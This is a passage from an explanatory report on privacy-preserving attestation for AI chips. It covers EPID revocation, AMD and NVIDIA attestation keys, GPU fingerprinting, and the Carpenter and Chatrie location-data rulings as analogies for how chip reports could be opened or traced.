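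Anada, Fukumitsu and Hasegawa let the signer choose who can open a signature, in *Group Signatures with Designated Traceability over Openers' Attributes* (2023). The signer might choose only the head of its own department, although the group's manager can still open every signature. An operator under suspicion would naturally choose a friendly opener. But the choice is visible on the signature, so a verifier could reject any report whose chosen opener it didn't accept.

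## Intel EPID: shutting out a chip without learning which one it is

Message-dependent opening and accountable tracing both restrict an opening authority. Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), an anonymous signature scheme that Intel developed for its chips, has no such authority. Nobody, including Intel, has a key that shows which chip made a signature, but a verifier can still refuse further signatures from a chip that has misbehaved. *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation* (Jeudy and Sanders, 2026) puts EPID's deployment at billions of chips.

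EPID grew out of direct anonymous attestation, a scheme for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that stores keys and signs reports about the computer it sits in. In the scheme's most private mode, verifiers could block a compromised TPM only if its secret key had become public. If a thief extracted the key and kept it secret, verifiers had to keep accepting signatures made with it. In *Enhanced Privacy ID* (2007), Brickell and Li set out to let verifiers block such a chip without making signatures traceable. Their 2010 paper, *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation*, cut signature size from 2,800 bytes to 257.

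### A random number and its secret power

When a chip joins, it picks a random secret f and sends the issuer a commitment, a number that fixes f without revealing it. The issuer certifies the commitment and knows which chip it has admitted, but never learns f.

For each signature, the chip picks a random number B and calculates T = B^f. Brickell and Li call this result K, but here K already refers to a chip. The signature contains B, T, and a zero-knowledge proof that T = B^f and that the chip has a certificate for the same f.

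The pair (B, T) works like the tracing tags in the 2004 traceable signature, so a verifier without f can't link a chip's reports. With a modulus of 23 and a secret f of 7, B = 8 gives T = 12 and B = 9 gives T = 4, as in the example for that scheme. There, the manager records the secret when the member joins, but in EPID it stays inside the chip. Anyone who learned f could trace the chip's signatures without further information, but no one has it.

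### When the secret leaks

Suppose an attacker extracts f from a chip and publishes it. A revocation manager, which may be the same organisation as the issuer, adds f to a list. Verifiers then raise the B in each new report to the power f and reject the report if the result is T. This takes one exponentiation for each key on the list, and the chips don't have to do anything.

Like a 2004 tracing trapdoor, f works equally well on stored and new reports. If K's secret leaks, anyone with it and the three verifiers' archives can identify all 3,000 of K's reports, including the first owner's 1,800.

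Brickell and Li kept this feature to penalise the revoked platform. They point out that the issuer can't impose the penalty at will, because it doesn't know f. That is a fair defence against a prying issuer, but the penalty can affect the wrong person. As in the 2005 scheme with tokens for periods, a second owner who extracts K's secret can recognise the first owner's reports without publishing anything.

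The number f doesn't identify the chip, but the manager also needs the certificate to confirm that a leaked key is genuine. The issuer calculated part of that certificate when the chip joined, so it can look up the chip if it kept its records. A complete leaked key can therefore be used to open K's reports as well as trace them.

### Blocking the signer of one bad report

Brickell and Li illustrate their alternative with film piracy. An attacker breaks into one chip and uses its EPID key to get a server to issue a content key, which unlocks protected films. The attacker builds the content key into a copying program but never publishes the EPID key. Investigators who find the program can extract the content key and look up the EPID signature that the server received when it issued that key. They still don't know f or whose chip it was, but they have B and T.

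The manager puts this pair on a signature revocation list. From then on, a verifier sends the latest list with its challenge, and every chip must prove that its own f doesn't turn any listed B into the T paired with it.

A chip could do this by raising the listed B to the power f and showing that the result isn't the listed T. But the result would be the same every time for that entry, so verifiers could use it to link the chip's reports. As Jeudy and Sanders explain, the 2007 scheme avoids this by disguising the entry. The chip raises both listed numbers to a new random power r, then raises the disguised B to the power f. It sends all three results and proves in zero knowledge that it calculated them correctly.

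For example, suppose the list contains K's pair (8, 12), and the modulus is still 23:

| Chip | r | 8^r | 12^r | (8^r)^f | Equal to 12^r? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent chip, f = 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 8 | No |
| Same chip, next report | 5 | 16 | 18 | 9 | No |
| K, f = 7 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| K, another attempt | 5 | 16 | 18 | 18 | Yes |

The innocent chip passes both times, and K fails no matter which r it uses. With numbers of realistic size, nobody could tell that (6, 3, 8) and (16, 18, 9) came from the same chip.

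If the manager lists the day 800 report that evening, then from day 801 onward K can't produce a valid report for any verifier that uses the updated list. Listing the report doesn't reveal that it, or any other report, came from K. Verifiers can't use the new entry to search their archives either, because each proof covers only the list that the chip received when it signed, so the first owner's 1,800 reports stay anonymous.

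The same result is frustrating for an investigator, because the authority knows that it has stopped a chip but not whose chip it was or whether the chip had done anything similar before. The authority also never receives K's remaining 600 reports, which might have shown what the chip did next.

The 2007 paper also adds revocation on the issuer's recommendation. In direct anonymous attestation, an issuer that discovered a compromised chip after admitting it had no way to block it, since it didn't know f. Jeudy and Sanders note that an EPID issuer could collect, at registration, the information it needs to put a chip on the revocation list later. An issuer that knew K's serial number could then block K without learning which reports K had signed.

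Another option is to revoke the whole group and make every other member get a new certificate. Jeudy and Sanders consider this an extreme measure, suitable for something like the theft of an authority's secret keys. Blocking K this way would force the other 9,999 chips to rejoin. Smaller groups would reduce the disruption, but every signature reveals the signer's group, so each signature would have fewer possible signers.

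### What a refusal gives away

K can check the list before it signs, find its own report there and stop, so it doesn't have to send a proof that fails. In Brickell and Li's 2007 security model, the verifier can't tell whether a device stopped because it was revoked or because it never belonged to the group.

That model covers only the cryptography. If K connects from its operator's network address, the verifier sees whose machine broke off the exchange after receiving the list. Compulsory reporting creates the same problem even if every connection is anonymous. An operator that must account for 4,000 reports a day from its 4,000 chips will be one short on day 801 and will have to explain why.

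A dishonest verifier could exploit this by sending each chip a list containing a single old report, over connections it can identify, and seeing which chip refuses. That would open the report without an opening key. Repeating this with other reports would let the verifier piece together a chip's history. The formal definition of anonymity doesn't rule out this attack, because it considers only lists that contain no signatures from the two chips the attacker is trying to tell apart.

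In Brickell and Li's proposal for using EPID in driving licences, a small processor in the licence checks that a revocation list is authentic before answering a verifier. This stops the verifier from making up its own list, although it could still ask the revocation manager for a suspiciously short one. If the manager had to publish every list, operators could watch for short ones.

Jeudy and Sanders instead want any verifier to be able to keep its own revocation list, so that it can block a chip without asking an authority. A malicious verifier might then list malformed entries to extract information about a chip's secret, and they prove that their scheme withstands this. They also prove that an attacker can't block an honest chip by forging an entry in its name. But a correctly formed entry still makes its signer refuse to sign, as revocation requires.

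### Why the designers left out the opening key

An opening key would have made revocation simpler, because the manager could have opened the bad signature, found the chip and added it to a list. Brickell and Li rejected this because the manager could then identify the signer of any signature without the user knowing.

EPID's designers wanted users to know whether anyone could be tracing them. A user whose platform is on a revocation list knows that it has been revoked or may be traced. If it isn't on any list, the designers argue, the user can be sure that nobody can trace it, including the issuer and the manager. In accountable tracing, by contrast, the manager can trace a suspect in secret and only has to admit it later.

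The promise holds only while f stays inside the chip, since a stolen f won't appear on any list if the thief doesn't publish it. Users also have to make some effort to check, because verifiers don't send chips the list of leaked keys.

Brickell and Li could give up opening partly because they needed revocation for few purposes. They expected it to be rare, because extracting a key takes a physical attack on the hardware. They saw no need to revoke a chip that is sold or even stolen, because it is still genuine and EPID authenticates the platform, not its user. This is enough for a film service that wants to exclude software that imitates hardware. But a regulator of AI chips would often be concerned with what an owner is doing with a genuine chip, and would then need to find that owner.

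### Basenames: linking without an authority

EPID chips normally choose B at random. A verifier can instead ask a chip to calculate B from an agreed text, called a basename. The chip then gets the same B, and therefore the same T, each time it uses that basename. Direct anonymous attestation also had this option, with the verifier's name as the text.

Suppose verifier 2's name produces B = 8. K's reports to verifier 2 then all contain T = 12, while reports from the chip with f = 4 all contain T = 2. Verifier 2 can therefore link all 1,000 reports K sends it, including the 600 from the first owner's time, without an opening key, a suspicion or anyone's approval. It still doesn't know that the chip is K, but tracing any one report to K would trace them all.

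The other verifiers' names produce different values of B, so they can't match the reports K sends them with the ones it sends verifier 2. In direct anonymous attestation, this also limited blocking, because verifier 2 could reject any report with T = 12 but couldn't tell the others which T to look for. Brickell and Li add that privacy advocates disliked the option because it let verifiers link transactions.

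Intel's *In-Depth Explanation of Basenames* gives two examples of why a verifier might use a basename. A shop could build an advertising profile of each anonymous customer, without being able to combine it with other shops' profiles. A voting machine could stop people from voting twice, using a separate basename for each office so that nobody can follow a voter from one contest to another.

The voting example suggests how to limit linking for AI chips. Besides the verifier's name, a basename can include a period, as in a list signature, and this determines how many of K's reports have the same T:

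| Text of the basename | K's reports with the same T | From the first owner |
|---|---|---|
| One text used by all three verifiers | 3,000 | 1,800 |
| Verifier 2 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Verifier 2, days 781–810 | 30 | 0 |
| Verifier 2, day 800 | 1 | 0 |

With the 30-day basename, verifier 2 could look for other odd reports around day 800, but it could do so for every chip in the group, not only for K.

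Intel warns that a basename creates a pseudonymous identifier unique to the platform, and says users should be told about its use and have control over it. An operator who must report using a basename the verifier chooses has little control, so a reporting rule would have to specify which basenames verifiers may request.

### A later owner who questions the chip

A signature scheme has forward anonymity if old signatures stay anonymous even after an attacker takes over the computer that made them. In *One TPM to Bind Them All* (2017), Camenisch, Chen and colleagues proposed a fix for a known flaw that prevented forward anonymity in TPM 2.0, a version of the TPM standard that supports several forms of direct anonymous attestation.

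A TPM does not reveal its secret, but the TPM 2.0 specification let the host computer have it raise any number to the power of that secret. An attacker who controlled the computer could take B from an old signature, have the TPM raise it to that power, and compare the result with the signature's T. If they matched, this TPM had made the signature. The attacker could do this without extracting the secret, but the flaw also made extraction easier. On one common type of 256-bit curve, it could reduce the security from 128 bits to 85.

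If AI chips had the same flaw, K's second owner could use ordinary commands to find the first owner's reports. A copy of the verifiers' archives for the first 600 days would contain 18 million reports, and the 1,800 that matched would be K's.

Camenisch and colleagues changed the interface so that the TPM takes a text and hashes it to get B, which means the attacker can no longer submit a B it has chosen. This conflicts with signature-based revocation, in which a chip has to do calculations with the B from other chips' signatures. They solved that by listing the text behind each B, but signatures then have to include their texts, so an attacker can give the TPM the text from an old signature and get the old T back.

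Their schemes therefore provide forward anonymity only for signatures without a basename, and only if the designers leave out signature-based revocation. By the time the paper appeared, the Trusted Computing Group, which maintains the standard, had adopted some of the changes and was reviewing the rest.

So the chip's next owner can use this revocation method to help identify the previous owner's reports, even though the method identifies nobody when an authority uses it. An AI chip might avoid this by choosing B inside its protected hardware and accepting only lists signed by the revocation manager. A TPM would be a poor model for such a chip because it relies on the computer around it for much of the work.

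### Proofs that grow with the list

In the 2010 scheme, a chip performs four exponentiations to sign when the signature revocation list is empty. Each entry on the list adds three for the chip and two for the verifier. If the chip combines the proofs, each entry adds only two for the chip and one for the verifier. With 1,000 entries and no combining, the chip needs about 3,000 exponentiations per report, and verifier 2 needs 20 million a day to check reports from 10,000 chips. At a tenth of a millisecond each, those 20 million would take one processor core just over half an hour, so the workload is manageable for daily reports.

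A large quantum computer would break the scheme, as it would the 2004 traceable signature. Lattice versions should resist such an attack, but their signatures are far larger. For a list of 1,000 entries, an earlier lattice scheme needed 854 MB per signature. A scheme based on hash functions needed about 11.5 MB, and a chip would take close to 90 seconds to produce each signature.

Jeudy and Sanders reduced this to about 5.4 MB. In the earlier lattice scheme, the chip disguises every entry with secret random numbers, sends the results, and proves in zero knowledge that each is correct. In the new one, the disguise comes from a public hash, so the verifier can calculate it without help. The chip sends only a short, compressible set of numbers for each entry, and its zero-knowledge proof stays the same size however long the list gets. A signature takes up about 118 KB plus roughly 5 KB per entry:

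| Entries on the list | One signature | All 30 million reports |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 172 KB | 5 TB |
| 100 | 649 KB | 19 TB |
| 1,000 | 5.4 MB | 163 TB |
| 10,000 | 53 MB | 1,600 TB |

Jeudy and Sanders haven't implemented the scheme, so they give no running times, but they expect it to be faster than the hash-based one. If the authority had blocked 1% of the 10,000 chips, the list would have 100 entries and the verifiers could store the reports easily. A long list would be a problem, which an opening key avoids. An authority that knows which chips it has blocked can, for example, refuse to renew their certificates, which adds nothing to other chips' reports.

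### Why Intel's servers stopped using EPID

Intel used EPID to attest its Software Guard Extensions (SGX), the technology behind the secure enclaves in its processors, and ran the service that checked the signatures. According to Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018), it chose EPID to protect privacy. The same article introduced an alternative for data centres that uses ordinary ECDSA signatures and lets companies run their own attestation services.

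Intel then moved to the alternative, ECDSA attestation. According to its support pages, third-generation Xeon Scalable server processors support only ECDSA attestation. Intel shut down the EPID service on April 2, 2025, explaining that many of the products that relied on it were no longer serviced and that newer ones didn't support it.

That explains the timing of the shutdown, but not why Intel built newer processors without EPID. Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* lists the needs the alternative serves. Some customers have networks that can't reach the internet, want to make attestation decisions themselves, or don't want to depend on a single verifier. The last need listed is to "prevent platform anonymity where it is not permitted". An Intel orientation guide also mentions environments whose requirements conflict with EPID's privacy properties. Anonymity was therefore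 one of several objections, and most of the others were about depending on Intel's own service.

A data-centre company that checks its own machines wants to know which one has failed, so it has no reason to make their reports anonymous. A home computer owner using a film service has much more to gain from anonymity, and an AI company reporting to a regulator might too. Intel's move away from EPID is therefore weak evidence of whether AI companies would want anonymous reports. But they couldn't simply switch on EPID in Intel's current servers, because those servers' reports use ordinary certificates.

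## Server chips today: reports that already name the chip or its cloud provider

Like Intel's current servers, AMD's and NVIDIA's data-centre chips sign their reports with ordinary certificates, so a verifier can tell where a report came from without an opening key. Most reports identify the chip itself. AMD also offers cloud companies a key that identifies only the company, which is closer to anonymous reporting than anything NVIDIA documents for its GPUs.

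### AMD's chip key and company key

Many AI servers depend on AMD's server CPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that NVIDIA's confidential computing, which protects data while a GPU is working on it, needs an AMD or Intel CPU with matching features. For AMD CPUs, they recommend SEV-SNP, which encrypts the memory of a virtual machine (the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents) so that the cloud company's software can't read it.

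The customer's virtual machine can ask the processor's firmware for a report. According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), the report includes 64 bytes that the customer chooses (enough for a nonce), a measurement of the virtual machine's starting state, and an identifier unique to the chip.

Either of two keys can sign the report. The chip key, which AMD calls the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), is derived from the firmware's version numbers and secrets unique to the chip. A security update therefore changes the key, but reports can still be traced to the same chip because the key's certificate contains the chip's hardware identifier, which stays the same. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), anyone who wants the certificate sends that identifier to AMD's server, which makes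 a new certificate for each request. Unless people save the certificates, AMD could therefore learn which chips' reports they are checking.

The company key is the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key, or VLEK. AMD keeps a secret seed for each cloud company and product. The company sends AMD the identifier of one of its machines and a firmware version, and AMD calculates a key from the seed and the version. AMD then encrypts the key so that only that machine can decrypt it, and the company installs it. All the company's machines with the same product and firmware version therefore have the same signing key. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) shows that the certificate contains the company's identifier instead of the chip's.

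This works like a group signature in which all the members share one key and there is no opening authority. Even AMD can't tell from the signature which machine signed, although it knows from the requests which machines each company runs. The drawback is that someone who extracts the key from one machine can sign as any of the others, and nobody can tell from the forged reports which machine leaked it. EPID avoids this by giving each chip its own secret.

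### Masking the identifier, and what it leaves for chip K

To hide the chip, the cloud company must have the firmware both fill the report's identifier field with zeros and sign the report with the company key. Glaze (2024) notes in *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP attestation report* that if the chip key signs the report instead, the verifier can still read the identifier in the certificate. If the field isn't zeroed, the identifier is in the report itself. A separate option masks the key, but the firmware then leaves the report unsigned, so it proves nothing.

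The customer's virtual machine normally chooses the key, so a customer who wants to know which chip the machine is running on can ask for the chip key. The cloud company can prevent this by disabling that key when it starts the virtual machine.

Suppose all 10,000 chips in the running example are AMD processors with the same firmware, both of K's owners are cloud companies, and the second one has 4,000 of the chips. By the end of day 1,000, the verifiers can start from the report of day 800 and find this many of K's reports from their identifiers and certificates:

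| Signing key | Identifier field | Report names | K's reports at verifier 2 | At all three | From the first owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip key | Shown | K | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,800 |
| Chip key | Masked | K, in the certificate | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,800 |
| Company key | Shown | K and the company | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,800 |
| Company key | Masked | The company | None | None | None |

The company key with a visible identifier discloses the most. It shows K's whole history, and also that K belonged to one company until day 600 and to another from day 601. A considerate verifier could use this to leave out the first owner's reports, but the verifier would also know which company they came from.

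With the company key and a masked identifier, the report of day 800 could have come from any of the second owner's 4,000 chips, and the first owner's reports have a different company's name on them. But nobody can use cryptography to open the report, so an investigator would have to ask the company, which might be the suspect, to check its own records. The company itself also loses all privacy, because verifier 2 can still count its 4,000 reports a day.

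Other fields can link reports even under this setting. The firmware gives each virtual machine a random report identifier that stays the same until it shuts down. If a single virtual machine produced K's reports from day 781 to day 840, verifier 2 could link 60 of them, and the three verifiers together could link 180. If the cloud company moves the virtual machine to another processor, the identifier moves with it, so the linked reports would then track the customer instead of the chip.

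If a customer signs the configuration of its virtual machines, every report also contains a digest of the customer's public key. A verifier could use the digest to link that customer's reports across chips, cloud companies and years of restarts. To protect customers, a reporting system would have to change or remove these fields as well.

### NVIDIA's GPUs

Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a key fused into each GPU, which the chip's protected hardware uses to establish the GPU's identity. McDougall and colleagues add that on the H100 this key pair is unique to the device and comes with an identity certificate. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what a verified report establishes, including checks on the report's certificate chain and an entry called "Universal Entity Id". An older version also includes the GPU's UUID, another identifier.

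Someone who checks the raw reports can therefore link two reports from one GPU through the device certificate, and someone who receives only the verified results can link them through the identifier. NVIDIA lists no option to mask the identifier and no company-wide key. The claims for its newer Blackwell GPUs have the same structure and content as those for Hopper GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*.

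The current format can also list a GPU's connections to the switches that join it to other GPUs. Two GPUs connected to the same switches are probably in the same machine, so a verifier could use these connections to group reports from different chips.

Verifiers that never share their archives may still be sending every report to the same place. A verifier can check reports locally with NVIDIA's software or use an online service, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. Intel says its own attestation service forwards the GPU part of a report to NVIDIA's service. If all three verifiers did the same, NVIDIA would receive all 3,000 of K's reports.

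The newer formats might allow more privacy. They separate the overall result from the claims about each GPU, and the result contains only a digest of those claims. An operator could show a verifier the result from NVIDIA's service and withhold the claims. To open one report later, the operator would hand over the claims, and the verifier would check that they matched the digest. NVIDIA doesn't describe this use. A verifier that could predict everything in the claims except the identifier could still try all 10,000 identifiers until one gave the right digest. NVIDIA would also know which GPU each result was about.

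Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's opt-in monitoring service, collects far more than occasional reports. TechSpot reports that its dashboard shows the physical location of GPUs and breaks a fleet down into sites and individual machines, using data that each operator's software sends to NVIDIA's cloud. By 2026 it was free for operators of Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, according to Converge Digest. NVIDIA says the service contains no hardware tracking technology, kill switch or backdoor, Converge Digest reported when it was first announced. Operators can read the source code of the software they install to see what it collects. But those who join still give NVIDIA a history of their fleet, sorted by machine, and no cryptography limits how much of it NVIDIA can look up.

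### Opening and tracing cost the same

When every report contains a fixed identifier, opening a report means reading one field, and tracing a chip means searching an archive for reports with the same value. In a few minutes on a laptop, Verifier 2 can sort its 10 million reports into 10,000 histories of 1,000 reports each. It can do this before anything suspicious happens, without asking an authority or leaving a record that anyone else can inspect. If the three verifiers pool their archives, each history grows to 3,000 reports.

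The identifier names a chip and not its owner, but one piece of evidence linking the two is enough to identify the owner. If verifier 2 obtains an invoice with K's identifier on it, or receives one report from the second owner's network address, it can attach a company's name to every report K produced while that company owned it.

Requiring verifiers to delete old reports could restore some of the difference between opening one report and tracing a chip's whole history. Suppose each verifier has to delete reports after 90 days. At the end of day 800, verifier 2 would have only K's reports from days 711 to 800, and the three verifiers together would have 270 reports, none of them from the first owner. At the end of day 650, however, 40 of verifier 2's 90 reports would still be from the first owner. Operators would also have to trust the verifiers to delete every copy, whereas a token for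 one period can't reveal reports from other periods, however long someone keeps those reports.

### Recognising the silicon without a key

Giving K an anonymous signature would remove the identifier from the report, but it would not hide the chip's physical differences from other chips. Manufacturing leaves small differences in speed between chips of the same model, and software can measure them.

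Researchers first used chip fingerprinting to track people on the web. In *DRAWNAPART* (2022), a website gives one part of a visitor's graphics processor a slow task while the other parts finish at once, so the total time shows how fast that part is. Repeating this across the chip produces a fingerprint that can distinguish devices with identical hardware and software. Bitdefender reports that the researchers used 2,550 devices and that adding the fingerprint to an existing tracking method extended the typical tracking time from 17.5 to 28 days.

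In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose using such differences to check where AI chips are. They worry that someone with physical access could extract a chip's key, move the chip, and leave a decoy that uses the key to answer location checks. In their method, the GPU's processing blocks race to increment a shared counter, and the order they reach it in differs between chips. A number called a seed changes the details of the race, so each seed produces a different fingerprint and a decoy can't replay an old one.

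The experiment used 24 rented NVIDIA H200s and two seeds, with 10 runs for each combination of GPU and seed. Eight of the 10 runs served as the registered record and the other two as tests. The closest record belonged to the right GPU in 98.8% of the tests. Taking the better match from two test runs raised the figure to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

This is impressive for 24 GPUs but is weak evidence of how well the method would work with 10,000, where many more chips could resemble K. Even if single-run accuracy stayed at 98.8%, verifier 2 would attribute about 120 reports a day to the wrong chip. Tee and Happel expect larger groups to need more runs. They also say the effects of transport, power cycling and temperature still need testing, all of which matter for a chip that changes hands.

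Registration could also be slow. K needs a fresh seed for each of its 3,000 reports, and each run takes 2.9 seconds. At eight runs per seed, someone would have to run K for about 19 hours before selling it.

The length of each run also makes cheating easier. Someone who made the function 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough time for a signal to travel through optical fibre to a place 2,900 km away and back. Tee and Happel acknowledge that they haven't ruled out faster versions or simulations of a chip, and suggest developing many fingerprinting functions so that an attacker can't prepare for all of them.

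The fingerprint in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* is a map of how long each processing block takes to reach different parts of the chip's memory. Any customer who rents the GPU can make one. On an RTX 5090 at full load, the map varied by a median of only 0.09 clock cycles over six hours. The method also distinguished this GPU from an RTX PRO 6000, a different product, with 100% accuracy. The study used only five GPUs, all different models, so it did not test whether timing can tell apart two GPUs of the same model, which picking out K would require. The paper relies on earlier research for that claim.

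If these methods do scale, they will conflict with anonymous reporting. Anyone who has K's registered fingerprints could identify K in any report that includes a fingerprint, even if the signature hides K's identity. The registered fingerprints would work like a tracing trapdoor, but nobody could replace them because they describe the silicon itself. Giving K a new key when it changes hands would protect the first owner from a leaked trapdoor but not from a fingerprint.

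A verifier without the registered records could build its own by sending every chip the same seed each day and grouping similar answers. To prevent this, a separate location service could check the fingerprints and tell verifiers only that a registered chip had passed. That service could then trace every chip, so operators would need to trust it as much as they would an opening authority.

### Addresses, timing and workloads

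A verifier can also link reports by their route and time of arrival. The operator's network address is the most direct link. Without it, a verifier could often still group anonymous reports by site if it measured the reply times used in location checks from enough landmarks.

A chip that reports at the same time every day can often be traced by its timing. Suppose each of the 10,000 chips picks a random second of the day and always reports to verifier 2 at that second. About 89% of the chips would share their second with no other chip, so verifier 2 could link most chips' reports from the time alone. Picking a new random time every day would prevent this.

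Penrose hides addresses by sending each batch of GPU data over a new Tor route. McDougall and colleagues measured the delay this adds and found that 90% of batches arrived within eight seconds. With 100,000 GPUs, the server receives about 270 batches in that time, so each batch is mixed with many others. Verifier 2 receives only one report every 8.6 seconds, so Tor's delay would barely mix its reports. The chips could wait a random time of up to an hour before sending, which would mix each report with about 400 others.

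The contents of a Penrose batch can still link it to others. Each batch includes a hash of the sequence of operations in the program the GPU was running, which lets the server combine data about the same program. The hash hides the program's name and code, but if only one company runs a program, every batch with that hash comes from that company. The server could then follow the company's activity over time, though it couldn't identify the company. McDougall and colleagues accept that the server can count how often each anonymous program appears, which is harmless for popular software but less so for a secret training run.

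Penrose also doesn't prove that a real GPU sent the data. It assumes that the two servers follow the rules and don't collude, and it leaves the problem of fake data from users to later additions. One suggested addition is for each H100 to sign its data with its own key. This would prove that a real GPU sent the data, but the key's certificate would let the server link the batches that Tor had kept apart. The paper also suggests an anonymous scheme such as EPID, which would avoid this.

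An anonymous signature sent through Tor after a random delay would work for reports about configuration or activity, but not for location checks, because a landmark has to time a direct, immediate reply. An operator that has to prove where its chips are will therefore reveal something about which site is answering, even if the signature doesn't identify the chip.

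## Phone location data in court: one place and hour or months of movement

Phones leave location records with other organisations, much as chips would leave reports with verifiers, and US judges have had to decide how much of this data the police may see. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the police chose a man and collected months of his movements. In the Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the police started with a place and an hour and wanted to know whose phones had been there.

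Both cases concerned the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. If collecting a record counts as a search, the police normally need a warrant. To issue one, a judge has to find a fair probability that the search will produce evidence of a crime. If collecting the record isn't a search, the amendment doesn't limit how much the police collect.

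### 127 days of one man's movements

In April 2011, police arrested four men over a string of armed robberies of electronics and phone shops around Detroit. One confessed and gave the FBI his accomplices' phone numbers. According to McCubbin's *Summary* (2018) of the Carpenter ruling, the FBI then applied for court orders for records on 16 numbers. It only had to show reasonable grounds to think the records were relevant to the investigation, which is less than a warrant requires.

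One of the numbers belonged to Timothy Carpenter. The records showed which cell towers his phone had connected to, and when. One phone company produced 127 days of records and another produced two, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Carpenter v. U.S* (2018). The ACLU's *Carpenter v. United States* gives the total as 12,898 location points, about 101 a day. Each point placed the phone only within an area of one-eighth to four square miles, but prosecutors could still use the points to put it within two miles of the robberies.

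The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this was a search and that the FBI should have had a warrant. The government had relied on the third-party doctrine, a rule from the 1970s under which people who voluntarily give information to a bank or phone company lose their Fourth Amendment protection for it. Chief Justice Roberts declined to extend the rule to tower records. He wrote that a phone creates them automatically and that people can't avoid this without disconnecting the phone from the network.

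He also relied on the mosaic theory, the idea that a collection of facts can reveal something that none of them reveals alone. One tower record shows that a phone was in a certain part of Detroit at noon, while four months of records show where its owner spends most nights, and a trip across town every Sunday morning suggests that the owner goes to church. Two justices had used this reasoning in a 2012 case about a GPS tracker on a car. One of them, Justice Alito, nevertheless dissented in both Carpenter and Chatrie.

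Roberts was also troubled that the records reached into the past. Police can follow a suspect only after they have one, but phone companies kept tower records for up to five years, so police could look up where people had been before anyone suspected them. With their archives, the verifiers could likewise trace chip K's full history back to day 1, even though nobody suspects it until day 800.

One of the orders had asked for seven days of location data, and Roberts held that obtaining that much was enough to count as a search. In a footnote, he left open whether the police could obtain data for a shorter period without a warrant.

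Justice Kennedy, who dissented, thought the phone location records were ordinary business records that belonged to the phone companies. He also doubted that they were very intimate, because they located a phone only to an area of a dozen to several hundred city blocks and couldn't show where Carpenter lived. A chip's location measurements are even coarser, so his objection would apply more strongly to them. But chip reports can reveal a training run without any location data.

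### Three steps from a place to a name

On May 20, 2019, a man with a gun took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Security footage appeared to show him talking on a mobile phone. When other leads failed, the police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about phones that were inside a boundary at a certain time. Macdonald (2026) notes in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* that this reverses the logic of most investigations.

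The warrant went to Google, whose Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres, if the user had turned it on. More than 500 million people had. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Some early warrants demanded the identity of everyone in an area. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *United States of America v. Okello T. Chatrie* (2022), Google talked to Justice Department lawyers in 2018 and began objecting to warrants that didn't hide names at first and narrow the list. The result was a procedure with three steps, which produced the following in this case:

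| Step | Area | Time | Accounts | What the police received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within 150 metres of the credit union | 4:20 to 5:20 p.m. | 19 | Locations without names |
| 2 | Anywhere | 3:50 to 5:50 p.m. | 9 | Locations without names |
| 3 | No further location data | No further location data | 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers |

The circle covered about seven hectares. Besides the credit union, it included streets, homes, a hotel, a church and a restaurant, according to the Federalist Society. It could also include phones that had never been inside it, because Google's position estimates have a margin of error, and Google aims for only a 68% chance that the phone is within that margin.

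The longer record in step 2 helps the police rule out people, such as someone who was only driving past. It also showed that Okello Chatrie had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and left for a residential area straight afterwards. He was one of the three people whose names Google handed over, and the federal government charged him with the robbery.

To find the 19 accounts, Google had to check the stored locations of every Location History user, "numerous tens of millions" of people. Chatrie's lawyers called this a dragnet in the NACDL's *Mr. Chatrie's Post-Hearing Brief on "Geofence" General Warrant*. But the police learned almost nothing about people outside the circle, just as a clerk with K's trapdoor learns almost nothing about other chips, so the people inside the circle had a stronger complaint.

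### What the police saw of the bystanders

The police first asked for the longer records and the account details of all 19 users, and cut the list to nine only because Google insisted. Justice Jackson, who agreed with the majority in Chatrie but wrote separately, pointed out that nothing in the warrant prevented the original request.

Even the shorter list exposed private details, since the two hours of data for three of the nine users included trips to or from homes, a school and a hospital. Leaving out names gives limited protection, because someone who sees a phone arrive at a house can look up who lives there. The district court warned that piecing together an "anonymous" user's locations could reveal who the user was.

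Ordinary detective work also intruded on an innocent man's privacy. Before the police turned to Google, a woman told them that her ex-boyfriend was the robber. On her word alone, they found him, interviewed him and examined his phone before ruling him out. They probably learned more about him than about most of the people in the circle. A search by place can spare people this treatment if it leads to the right person sooner. The Supreme Court, citing a brief by the legal scholar Orin Kerr, noted that it is uncertain how often this happens.

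### The courts disagree about two hours

In 2022, the district court held that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment. It still let prosecutors use the evidence, because courts can admit evidence from an invalid warrant if the police relied on it in good faith. In *United States v. Okello Chatrie* (2024), a divided panel of the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit also allowed the evidence, but on the ground that there had been no search, since Chatrie had voluntarily given Google two hours of location data. The full appeals court reheard the case and affirmed the result in a single sentence in 2025, after splitting seven to seven on whether there had been a search.

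On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that there had been a search. It left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. The police can still collect phone location records with a valid warrant, or without one in an emergency. The ruling may not help Chatrie himself, because the good-faith rule may still allow the evidence against him to be used.

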